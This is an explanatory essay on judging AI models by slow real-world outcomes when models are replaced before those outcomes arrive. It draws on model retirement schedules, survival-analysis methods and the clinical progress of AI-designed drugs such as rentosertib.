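# Judging AI models by real-world outcomes when models are replaced before the outcomes arrive

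## Two timescales: when outcomes arrive and when models are replaced

AI models increasingly do work whose value can be judged only by later events. A model may propose a molecule that needs years of trials to show whether it helps patients, suggest a research idea that may or may not prove useful, or write software that has to run for a decade. The outcome is what counts in such cases, meaning what eventually happens in the world as a result of the model's output, rather than an expert's opinion of that output. These outcomes are slow to arrive, but companies release new frontier models, the most capable they offer at a given moment, every few months and withdraw old ones not long afterwards. By the time the outcome of a model's work is known, the people who relied on that model have often stopped using it.

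### Why outcomes matter once experts cannot judge

People mostly check AI output by reading it, as when an engineer reviews code or a panel of specialists scores a batch of answers. This works as long as the reader can spot the mistakes. It becomes less reliable as models take on problems that specialists cannot solve, because specialists without an independent answer judge by signs of quality, such as fluency and resemblance to good past work. They can then accept a wrong answer that has these signs or reject a right one that lacks them, particularly if the right answer departs from what the field believes.

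Chess has the same problem on a small scale. A club player can easily see who won a game, but if they grade a strong engine's moves one at a time, they will mark down some of the best ones because the point of those moves becomes visible only ten moves later.

Checking work against its outcome therefore does not depend on how well the checker understands the work. Outcomes can also show that experts as a group were wrong. Most drug candidates that enter human trials are never approved, even though experienced chemists and physicians backed them, so expert opinion was a weak guide in this field well before AI was involved. Outcomes are also measured in units that do not depend on how the work was done, such as patients recovered or hours of downtime, so the same measure can be used to compare a model, its rival and a human team.

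Besides arriving late, outcomes exist only for outputs that somebody acted on, so nobody learns how an untested molecule would have performed. They also depend partly on luck. A sound drug can fail in a badly run trial, and a research idea's success depends partly on the skill of the laboratory that takes it up. An evaluator needs many outcomes to average out this luck, and collecting them takes time, whereas an expert may give a verdict in an hour. Where experts can still judge reliably, their opinion is usually the better choice, so the case for using outcomes rests on the work where they cannot.

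### The delay D and the replacement interval R

Two quantities determine how serious a problem it is to wait for outcomes. The outcome delay, D, is the time from a model's output until its outcome is known. The replacement interval, R, is the time from a model's release until the next model replaces it for the same work. We call the older model the predecessor and the newer one its successor.

Suppose a company releases a new model every six months (R = 6 months), its customers switch on the day of release, and every output takes two years to show its result (D = 24 months). A model released in month 0 is replaced by its first successor in month 6. The outcome of its first output arrives in month 24, when the fourth successor is released, and the outcome of its last output arrives in month 30, when the fifth is released. No outcomes arrive during the model's six months of service.

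If a model produces an output t months after its release, the outcome is known at t + D, and the number of successors on the market by then is (t + D)/R, rounded down. As t runs from 0 to R, (t + D)/R rises from D/R to D/R + 1, so the range depends only on the ratio of the delay D to the release interval R. A product with a ten-year delay and a new model every 30 months has the same ratio as the example, so its model is also four to five generations behind when the outcomes arrive. An outcome can reach users while the model is still in service only if D is shorter than R.

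Real delays vary from one output to the next, and real customers do not all switch on release day. Outcomes also come from a whole system, which includes the model, its instructions, tools and memory, and the people who use it. Parts of that system change between releases. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in January 2026 the company shortened the time that GPT-5.2, then a current model in its chatbot ChatGPT, spent reasoning before it answered at two of its settings. The same change accidentally lowered a third setting, which OpenAI restored on 4 February. In between, on 22 January, OpenAI changed the instructions that give the model its default personality. Customers saw the same model name throughout these changes.

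Statisticians call this nonstationarity, meaning that the process producing the data changes over time, so old and new observations do not measure the same thing. Tossing one coin a thousand times teaches you a good deal about that coin. If someone swaps the coin after every hundred tosses, the thousand tosses give an average over ten coins, and at most a hundred of them are of the coin now in use. Collecting more data in the same way does not fix this. Replacing a model is usually the largest such change, but the history of GPT-5.2 shows that smaller ones happen while a single model is in use.

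### Outcomes that arrive at once

Some work avoids the problem because D is only minutes or days. A mathematician can check a model's proof with a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The result usually comes within minutes, and nobody needs to understand the argument to trust it, provided that the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Code that has to pass automatic tests is similar, as is a forecast of next week's sales. In all these cases D/R is close to zero. A model can accumulate thousands of outcomes in its first days, and users can run the same checks on its successor and have a new record almost immediately.

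How soon an outcome arrives depends on the question, however, and a single output can raise both a fast question and a slow one. A company can learn from tests today whether a program handles the cases they cover, but it will take three years to learn whether the program still runs three years from now, after other people have changed the code around it. A proof assistant can establish whether a theorem follows from its premises, but not whether other mathematicians will ever find a use for it. The fast question is often narrower, so evaluators who use only fast outcomes get an up-to-date record that omits much of what makes the work worth doing.

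### How long scientists keep using a model

For slow outcomes, the size of R matters most. The most detailed measurement of how quickly users move on from a model comes from science. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracks 62 large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) through the 108,514 papers that cite them. The models came out between 2019 and 2023 and range from RoBERTa and T5, which researchers mostly adapt for tasks such as classifying text, to GPT-4.

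Many papers mention a model only as background, so Trišović used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify each citing sentence within a three-sentence window according to whether the paper merely referred to the model, used it unchanged, or trained it further. Use and further training both counted as adoption if the model helped to generate the scientific result, but not if it only helped with writing. About a fifth of the papers, 22,504, qualified. Compared with hand-labelled sentences, the classifier mistook 6% of the background mentions for use and caught only 58% of the real uses. The missed uses have a limited effect because Trišović compares each model only with its own best year. If the classifier misses about the same share of uses every year, the whole curve is lower but peaks in the same year.

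Use typically rises after release, peaks and then falls. Trišović fitted such a curve to each model's yearly counts to estimate its time-to-peak (the model's age when use is highest) and its lifespan (how long use stays above half of that peak). In curves fitted to each release year as a group, time-to-peak fell from 4.0 years for 2019 models to 3.4 for 2020, 2.9 for 2021, 2.0 for 2022 and 1.5 for 2023. In the model-by-model estimates, each later year of release is associated with a 27% shorter time-to-peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, a model released four years after another would have about a third of its lifespan.

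A model's release year predicts these numbers better than almost anything else about it. Size, architecture and the type of organisation behind the model add little once the year is included. Controlling for size makes time-to-peak shorten slightly faster, at 30% a year. Trišović interprets this to mean that a model's useful life depends mostly on the competition it faces. The data are consistent with this but don't prove it.

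The estimates are least reliable for the newest models. The data stop at the end of 2025, so a 2023 model has only three yearly counts, and the type of curve Trišović used can pass exactly through any three points. Three counts therefore can't show whether the curve is a good fit. Trišović advises caution about the 2023 group for this reason, and also reran the analysis on models with longer histories. Time-to-peak shortens by about 24% for each later release year among models with at least three years of data, and by 18% among those with at least four. The shortening therefore appears to be real, but part of its steepness comes from the models with the least history, and the figure of 1.5 years is provisional.

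All of this concerns use in science, not how long a hospital, bank or software firm keeps a model in commercial service, which could be longer or shorter. Nearly all of the 62 models are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the files and run them indefinitely, so when use of one falls, it is usually because researchers have chosen something else, not because its maker has withdrawn it. Papers also appear months after the work behind them, so researchers probably moved on earlier than the curves suggest. The study covers only one of the two timescales. Trišović asks whether models now turn over faster than scientific methods mature, but leaves the question open because answering it would take data on how long methods take to mature.

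### Lead, succession and withdrawal

News coverage tends not to distinguish between a commercial model losing the lead, being superseded and being retired. A model loses the lead when a competitor's model scores higher. It is superseded when its provider releases a newer version but still offers the old one, and retired when the provider withdraws it. These events can be more than a year apart.

The lead changes fastest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch AI's 2026 count, GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about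 seven weeks.

Seven weeks measures the race between companies. Using it as R would be a mistake, because the new leader may cost more, come from a supplier with whom the customer has no contract, or excel at things the customer does not need. Replacing six months with seven weeks in the worked case would give about 15 generations of models within a 24-month delay, and very few users, if any, switch that often.

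A company can nevertheless replace its own models just as quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking on 5 March 2026, and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which announced its next main model, is dated 23 April, again seven weeks later. That autumn, OpenAI took only a week to release a successor in Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for office tasks and programming. GPT-6 Sol was released there on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* present as an improvement on it, followed a week later.

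A new model's release does not necessarily move users off the old one. When GPT-6 reached ordinary chats in October, ChatGPT automatically switched users who had selected "Latest" to it, while those who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed on that model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. In November, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-6 arrived in chat. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes the company's general policy of retiring models "two generations back".

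OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and announced in September that it would remove the model from ChatGPT, Work and Codex on 14 October, just under six months after release. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that developers could keep using it through the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. The removal from ChatGPT appears to have gone ahead, because OpenAI's help page on its ChatGPT models no longer mentioned GPT-5.5 at the end of October. This evidence is indirect, as the company's release notes for those weeks have no entry on the withdrawal.

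Earlier cases are better documented. According to OpenAI's notes, it removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 11 March. OpenAI publishes a separate calendar for the API, with dates that differ by many months.

| Model | Release, or date in the model's version name | Withdrawal from ChatGPT | Withdrawal from the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | scheduled for 11 December 2026 |
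| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | scheduled for 1 April 2027 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | announced for 14 October 2026 | no date as of 1 December 2026 |

GPT-5.1 lasted about four months in one product and will last more than sixteen in the other. Calling a model "retired" without naming the product therefore leaves out the fact that matters to its users. The providers' terms add to the confusion. On OpenAI's API calendar, a "deprecated" model still works but has a shutdown date. An earlier version of the page, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, used "legacy" for a model that no longer received updates. Only "shutdown" means that the model is no longer available.

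Withdrawing a model can also make it unclear which model did the work. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June 2026, existing conversations continued on the matching GPT-5.5 model, according to the copy of the announcement in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December 2026 Google routes API requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models. A company that logs only the model name in its request would credit the newer model's work to the older one, and might not discover the error until the outcomes arrived, if at all.

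Depending on the user, R ranges from weeks, for someone who adopts every new version the day it appears, to the model's whole life in the product, for someone who switches only when the provider forces them to. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 to stay in the API for sixteen months, so its first two-year outcomes will arrive eight months after the shutdown, too late even for users who keep it to the end. Older models lasted longer. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o is due to be shut down in January 2027, after 29 months, so a customer who used it throughout would see the two-year outcomes of its first five months of work while still able to use it.

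That comparison suggests that API lifetimes are also shrinking, but it is weak evidence of a trend because a list of shutdown dates includes only those recent models that are being retired early. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had no shutdown date at the start of December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), and may outlast GPT-5.

OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it removes a generally available model from the API, so that customers can test a replacement. The recommended replacement can change in that time. In mid-November the company recommended GPT-6.1 Sol to customers leaving GPT-5, and by 1 December it recommended GPT-6.2 Sol. It advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and new models and compare outputs, latency and cost. Customers can do this well within the notice period, but if the outcomes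 of their work take two years to arrive, they will have none for the new model after six months.

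## How much of a model's record is known when it is replaced

In the earlier example, every outcome took two years to arrive, so none arrived before the model was replaced. In practice, some projects collapse within weeks while others run for a decade, so part of the record is known by the time the model is replaced. A short calculation gives the size of that part, but it often does not resemble the rest of the record.

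### The matured share

Suppose a model produces work at a steady rate from its release until its replacement R months later. Let F(u) be the probability that an outcome arrives within u months of the output. Work done t months after release has had R − t months to mature when the successor appears, so its outcome has arrived with probability F(R − t). The average over the model's whole time in service is the matured share:

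matured share = (1/R) ∫₀ᴿ F(u) du

With a fixed delay D, F jumps from 0 to 1 at D. The share is then 1 − D/R if D is shorter than R, and zero if D is longer.

The exponential distribution is a simple way to let delays vary. Under it, a pending outcome is equally likely to arrive in any coming month, however long it has been pending already. If the mean delay is m, then F(u) = 1 − e^(−u/m), and the integral gives

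matured share = 1 − (m/R)(1 − e^(−R/m))

For m = 24 months and R = 6 months, R/m is 0.25 and 1 − e^(−0.25) is 0.221. Multiplying by m/R = 4 gives 0.885, and subtracting that from 1 gives a matured share of about 12%.

| Mean delay m | Matured at replacement (R = 6 months) |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 83% |
| 6 months | 37% |
| 12 months | 21% |
| 24 months | 12% |
| 60 months | 5% |

When m is several times R, the share of outcomes known at replacement is close to R/(2m), so releasing models twice as often roughly halves what customers know about each one by then. In the 24-month case, half of the outcomes don't arrive until about 14 months after the model is replaced, when its third successor is already on the market.

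The 12% also comes disproportionately from the model's first weeks. When the model is replaced, an output from release day has a 22% chance of having matured, and one from the final week has almost no chance. Early users are often still learning what to ask of a model, so their results may differ from those of later users.

Growth in usage over a model's life lowers the known share further, because more of the work is recent. The same happens in a growing epidemic, where most patients fell ill too recently to have died or recovered. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* gives the known fraction as 1/(1 + rT) if cases grow exponentially at rate r and delays are exponentially distributed with mean T. By this formula, a company whose use of AI has long doubled every year, with a mean delay of two years, would know about 42% of the outcomes across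 all its models. That figure would stay the same while the growth continued, because known and pending outcomes would grow at the same rate.

The same paper applied this correction to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong. The corrected estimate of the fatality rate as of 27 March was 18.1% (95% interval 10.5% to 28.1%), and the final rate was 17.2%. The correction works only when it is already known how long outcomes take.

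### Why early outcomes can mislead

The cases whose outcomes are known when a model is replaced are usually the ones that resolved fastest, and speed is often related to success, so they may not represent the rest. If they were a random sample of all cases, knowing only a small share of the outcomes would do little harm.

In a hypothetical group of 100 research projects that start together, 40 fail after one year, another 40 fail after four years, and the remaining 20 succeed after eight. At year five, the known success rate is 0 of 80, although the true rate is 20%. The known rate was also zero after the first year, but it is now based on 80 projects instead of 40, so the wrong figure looks better supported.

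The bias is in the opposite direction when failures come late. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which five crash in the first month and 25 fail in the third year, when the stored data outgrow a limit in the code. After one year 95% are still running, and after three years 70% are. An evaluator who treats the one-year figure as the programs' reliability counts the 25 that will fail later as successes.

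Drug development shows how an early record can look too good. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* reports an overall success rate for drug programmes of 11.2% for 2005 and 5.2% for 2013, with a rise afterwards. According to the paper, the figure for 2015, the last year in the data, is very likely too high. Its algorithm could classify a trial as failed only after enough time had passed, so recent failures were missing from the denominator. The same caution applies to any success rate quoted for AI-designed drugs while most of the programmes are still running.

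Tests of AI forecasters can have a similar fault. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined sets of past questions that researchers had kept because the answers were already known. A question such as whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can enter such a set early only if the answer is yes, because a no can't be confirmed until 2036. The answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one set, and at least 10% in another, could be inferred in this way.

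Leaving out pending cases is defensible when good and bad outcomes take about the same time to arrive. By 21 January 2020, four hospital patients with the new coronavirus in Wuhan had died and 25 had recovered. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* divided the deaths by these 29 resolved cases to estimate a fatality risk of 14%, with a 95% interval from 3.9% to 32%. Dividing by all cases would have counted every patient still in hospital as a survivor. The paper says its formula overestimates the risk if reports of deaths keep coming without matching reports of recoveries.

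A study of software shows how much the choice matters. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) followed lines of code in 120 projects to find which features of a line predict how long it lasts before somebody removes it. Analyzing only the removed lines discards three-quarters of the data and skews the rest, because a line written near the end of the study is included only if it was removed quickly. One of 15 features had a significant effect in that analysis, compared with six when the method used all the lines.

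### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

That method belongs to survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with the time until an event. A case is censored when observation stops before its outcome is known. Survival analysis keeps censored cases without guessing their outcomes, using the fact that the event had not happened by the time observation stopped.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator does this by breaking a long period into short steps. A patient's chance of surviving three days is the chance of surviving the first, times the chance of surviving the second for those who reach it, times the same for the third. Each step can use every case still under observation at that point, including those that drop out later. In the notation of *Survival Analysis Part I*, if n_j cases are under observation just before time t_j and d_j of them fail then, the surviving share is

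S(t_j) = S(t_(j−1)) × (1 − d_j/n_j), starting from S(0) = 1

Suppose a model wrote ten programs that went into service on different dates. Four have failed, after 2, 5, 8 and 12 months. The other six are still running after 6, 9, 10, 14, 15 and 18 months.

| Month | Under observation just before | Failures | Share surviving this step | Estimated share still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
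| 5 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 69% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 51% |

Only seven programs count at month 8, because two had already failed and one had been in service for just six months. Only four count at month 12, partly because observation of two more had ended by then. An estimated 51% of programs survive a year. Counting only programs with known outcomes would give 0%, since all four of those failed, and counting every pending program as a survivor would give 60%. The last step of the estimate is based on only four programs, so one more or one fewer failure would change the result considerably.

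For the 100 projects, the estimator correctly shows at year five that 80% have failed and 20% are unresolved. This removes the false impression that no project succeeds, but it doesn't show what will happen to the last 20.

### Competing outcomes

Projects can end in more than one way, and one ending rules out the others; a failed drug candidate, for example, cannot later be approved. Treating failures as censored when estimating the success rate is a common mistake, because it assumes that the failed projects could still have succeeded.

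Suppose 40 of 100 projects fail in the first year and 30 of the remaining 60 succeed in the second. If the failures count as censored, Kaplan–Meier gives a success rate of 30/60, or 50%, instead of the correct 30%. The Aalen–Johansen estimator gives the correct rate. For each time at which projects succeed, it multiplies the share of all projects still open (60% here) by the share of those that succeed then (50%), and it adds up these products over time. *Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2005) adapts Kaplan–Meier for a similar reason, to handle death and recovery jointly during an epidemic.

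Recording why code was changed or removed, and not only whether it was, can also change the verdict on AI work. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed code from AI agents and from people in 182 software projects for about a year. Developers changed or removed the two kinds of code at similar overall rates, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for the agents' code. However, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied the same design to their own data and found that the corrective result depended on which classifier they used to label the purpose of each change.

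Replacing a model can prevent the outcomes that would have been used to judge it. If a company has the new model rewrite the old model's programs, nobody will learn how long the originals would have run.

### What survival analysis cannot repair

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is valid only if pending cases face the same future risk as cases of the same age that remain under observation. This condition fails if owners switch off programs that have begun to misbehave, because those programs leave the record just before they would have counted as failures. It also fails if recent cases differ from older ones, which is likely when a different model produced them.

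Suppose an evaluator pools the records of six models, released six months apart, three years after the first release. Only the first model has work more than 30 months old, so everything the curve shows beyond month 30 comes from that model alone. Rahman and colleagues point out that in any study with a fixed end date, a longer observation window limits the sample to earlier contributions, so it changes which cases are included as well as how long they are followed.

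An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), shows how much the length of follow-up and the date of the work can matter. It tracked 648,959 lines of code from agents and people, giving each accepted contribution equal weight. By the end of 2025, developers had modified 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones, and the rest were censored. The paper compared the two groups with a hazard ratio, the rate at which developers modified agent lines divided by the rate for human lines in the same project. The ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days, so a two-week study would have found almost no difference. It was 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 afterwards.

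The later difference could partly reflect when the code was written. For the autonomous agent Devin, the ratio was 0.95 overall but 0.61 among contributions accepted after mid-May 2025. Survival also doesn't prove quality, since code may stay unmodified because nobody has found its defects yet. The researchers checked the purposes of later changes for signs of this and found none during the period they observed.

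No method of analysis can provide information about delays longer than the follow-up period. In *Will It Survive?*, the curve for agents that work under a developer's supervision stops at day 281 because developers accepted the first contribution from these agents in the data in late March 2025. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* put the mean time from first symptoms to death at 18.8 days, based on 24 deaths. The uncertainty interval extended to 49.7 days because a sample taken so early could not rule out that many deaths would take longer.

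An analyst can extend a curve by assuming a shape for it, but the result then depends mostly on that assumption. If 10% of programs fail in their first year, that year of data is consistent with a constant risk, which would bring the total to 65% after ten years. It is also consistent with all the faulty programs having already failed, which would leave the total at 10%.

### Chapelle's model of delayed conversions

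Online advertising faced late outcomes well before large language models did. Advertisers want to predict conversions, which are purchases or other chosen actions by people who saw an advertisement. Someone who has not bought anything today may still buy next week. Counting that person as a failure biases the prediction downwards, while waiting until everyone has decided leaves the advertiser with an outdated model. In one public dataset with a 30-day window, more than 58.7% of conversions came on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over the remaining time, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022).

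Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, dealt with this by fitting two models together. One is a logistic regression that predicts p, the probability that a person ever converts, from what the advertiser knows about them. The other predicts how long a conversion takes if there is one, using an exponential distribution with rate λ. If e days have passed without a conversion, there are two explanations. Either the person will never convert, which has probability 1 − p, or they will convert later, which has probability p·e^(−λe), where the first e is the mathematical constant. The probability that a silent case will still convert is therefore

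p·e^(−λe) / (1 − p + p·e^(−λe))

If 20% of clicks eventually lead to a conversion and the mean delay is ten days, the chance that a click will still convert is 13% after five days without a conversion and about 1% after thirty. A short wait is therefore weak evidence of failure, while a long one is nearly conclusive. After fitting, the advertiser keeps the conversion model and discards the delay model, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains.

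The exponential shape is a weak assumption. If a single exponential curve put 58.7% of conversions on the first day, only about 1% would come after day five. If the remaining conversions were instead spread evenly over the rest of the month, more than a third of all conversions would come after day five. Chapelle's model can fit better than a single curve because λ varies with the person and the advertisement. Later researchers dropped the fixed shape altogether.

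Advertisers can also learn more quickly than most evaluators of AI work how delays behave, because delays in advertising end within about a month and soon provide many complete cases. A laboratory that wants to estimate the delays in ten-year drug projects has to wait ten years for its first complete set of cases, or use delay data from projects that people ran without AI.

### How far a few matured outcomes go

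Even without any bias, a short record supports only weak claims. If n cases have matured and none has failed, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, unless n is small. This bound is the largest failure rate p that would still give a record with no failures at least a 5% chance. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

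If a model has produced 100 pieces of work and 12 have matured without a failure, the sample is too small for the shortcut. The exact upper bound on the failure rate is 22%, so a model that fails one time in six could plausibly have this record. If all 100 had matured without a failure, the bound would be 3%. To show a failure rate below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 matured cases with no failures. If only 12% of the model's work has matured by the end of its six months of service, it would have to produce about 2,600 pieces in that time. A similar calculation in hours of operation determines how long software must run before anyone can call it reliable.

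Each group of users also needs its own bound, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drugs. If 30 of 300 clean cases come from hospitals, the bound for hospitals is about 10%.

The cases must be independent too. Gurov found that teams tend to delete lines of code together, by removing a whole file or feature. Accounting for this widened the confidence intervals by a factor of 2.4 to 19, and the effective sample size was closer to the number of projects than to the number of lines. Three hundred programs that rely on one component written by a model may therefore amount to little more than a single test of that component.

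## Drugs designed with AI: results that date from earlier systems

Drug development is slow, and few drugs designed with AI have completed it. Rentosertib, the best-known drug designed with AI, entered its last stage of testing in September 2026, and the trial should run until the end of 2029. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, probably picked the biological target and designed the molecule between about 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

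### From target to approval

A drug programme usually begins with a target, most often a protein whose activity seems to drive the disease. Chemists look for a compound that changes what the protein does, improve it through rounds of laboratory and animal tests, and settle on one candidate. Work before the first human trial typically takes 2.5 to 4.5 years, according to S&P Global. Phase I tests the drug in a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, to check its safety and find a tolerable dose. Phase II tests whether it seems to work in patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. A regulator then reviews the data. The whole process can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to figures from the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* cited in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

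Phase II is the hardest phase to pass. Across the industry, 40% to 65% of drugs pass Phase I but only 29% pass Phase II, according to figures from the research firm PitchBook in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. At these rates, 12% to 19% of the drugs that enter human trials reach Phase III. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, puts the overall failure rate in human trials at about 90%. If so, roughly 50% to 85% of the drugs that reach Phase III succeed.

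AI has so far shortened mainly the part of drug development before Phase I. Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that his company needs 9 to 18 months to develop a drug candidate from scratch. After that, he says in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Clinical Research News, 2026), "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Saving three years at the start shortens a 15-year process by only a fifth, and the later stages have been getting slower. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that total development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, because trials took longer and companies left longer gaps between them. The wait for drug outcomes has therefore hardly changed, while AI companies are replacing their models faster and faster.

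### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Existing drugs can slow the disease but don't reverse it. Rentosertib blocks a protein called TNIK. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that Insilico developed the drug with two of its own programs. It identified TNIK with PandaOmics, which ranks possible targets by the evidence that links them to a disease. It designed the compound with Chemistry42, which generates and scores molecules.

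The early dates are estimates. The first patients in China entered Phase II in April 2023, as GEN's *Insilico's AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* reported at the time. Animal safety tests and a Phase I trial usually take about two years, so the molecule probably dates from around 2021. Singh reports 18 months from target to candidate, which puts the choice of TNIK at around 2019.

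| Date | Rentosertib | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| about 2019 | Insilico picks TNIK as the target | RoBERTa and T5 come out |
| about 2021 | Insilico has the molecule | GPT-3 is about a year old |
| April 2023 | first Phase II patients in China | GPT-4 is a month old |
| June 2025 | investigators publish the Phase IIa results | GPT-5 is two months away |
| September 2026 | Phase III dosing begins | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol |
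| end of 2029 | Phase III should end | unknown |

A drug takes about eight and a half years to go from molecule to the end of Phase III. If a developer replaces its AI model every six months, the model would go through 17 generations in that time.

The Phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China. According to GEN's *Insilico Plans Pivotal Trial for AI-Based IPF Candidate*, the investigators randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The investigators measured safety, which Insilico Medicine (2026) calls "manageable", and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Forced vital capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group.

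A gain in lung capacity would be remarkable in a disease where other drugs only slow the loss. But the four groups averaged 18 patients each, so a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference. The 60 mg group is also one of three that took the drug, and if a company highlights whichever group did best, that group's result will tend to overstate the true effect. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* quotes the investigators' call for longer trials in a larger and more varied sample "from around the globe".

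Phase III meets part of that request. With 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment, it is more than four times as large and as long as the earlier trial, but all 47 centres are in China. Its main measure is the yearly rate of decline in forced vital capacity, according to Respiratory Therapy, so even this trial uses a stand-in for how long and how well patients live. Insilico announced the trial on 7 July 2026, and dosing began in September, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

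In China, Insilico went directly to Phase III without a Phase IIb trial, the larger mid-stage study in which companies usually choose the dose. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company planned a combined Phase IIb/III study for the United States. Skipping Phase IIb saves time but will make a failure harder to interpret. If rentosertib does no better than the placebo, the fault may lie in the target identified with PandaOmics, the molecule designed with Chemistry42, or the dose the company chose based on data from 71 patients.

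### Zasocitinib and two candidates that failed

Zasocitinib, a pill for plaque psoriasis, is much closer to approval. The drugmaker Takeda bought it from the biotech Nimbus in a deal that BioSpace's *Takeda's $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off* values at $4 billion. The companies announced the deal in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so the molecule was designed before ChatGPT came out.

AJMC (2025) reported positive Phase III results in December 2025. According to Takeda, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and the programme's results cover nearly 3,000 patients. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the application for priority review, and it is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027. The European Medicines Agency has also begun a review.

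If approved, zasocitinib could become the first AI-discovered drug on the market, but people disagree about whether it qualifies. Nimbus designed it with Schrödinger, a company best known for software that uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. The drug qualifies if any computational design counts as AI, but may not if AI has to mean a system that learned from data.

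This disagreement affects the published counts. In March 2026, three months after zasocitinib's Phase III results, S&P Global reported that candidates discovered with AI had got no further than Phase II. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, name a cancer treatment from Moderna and Merck, not zasocitinib, as the most notable late-stage application. The treatment uses AI to select tumour targets for each patient. By contrast, *AI制药进入临床兑现关键期 国内龙头获近百亿美元合作* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, lists 15 AI-discovered programmes in Phase III, 56 in Phase II and more than 173 in human trials in total. It doesn't say who counted them or how.

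Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635 as a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but Bilodeau reports that the drug never got beyond an early-stage trial. Recursion dropped its drug REC-994 in May 2025 despite an earlier positive signal in Phase II, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. GPT-5 was released three months later, so this failure also can't be used to judge the models now in use. It is relevant to rentosertib, though, because the case for taking that drug to Phase III rests on a positive signal from a small Phase II trial.

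### Success rates across companies

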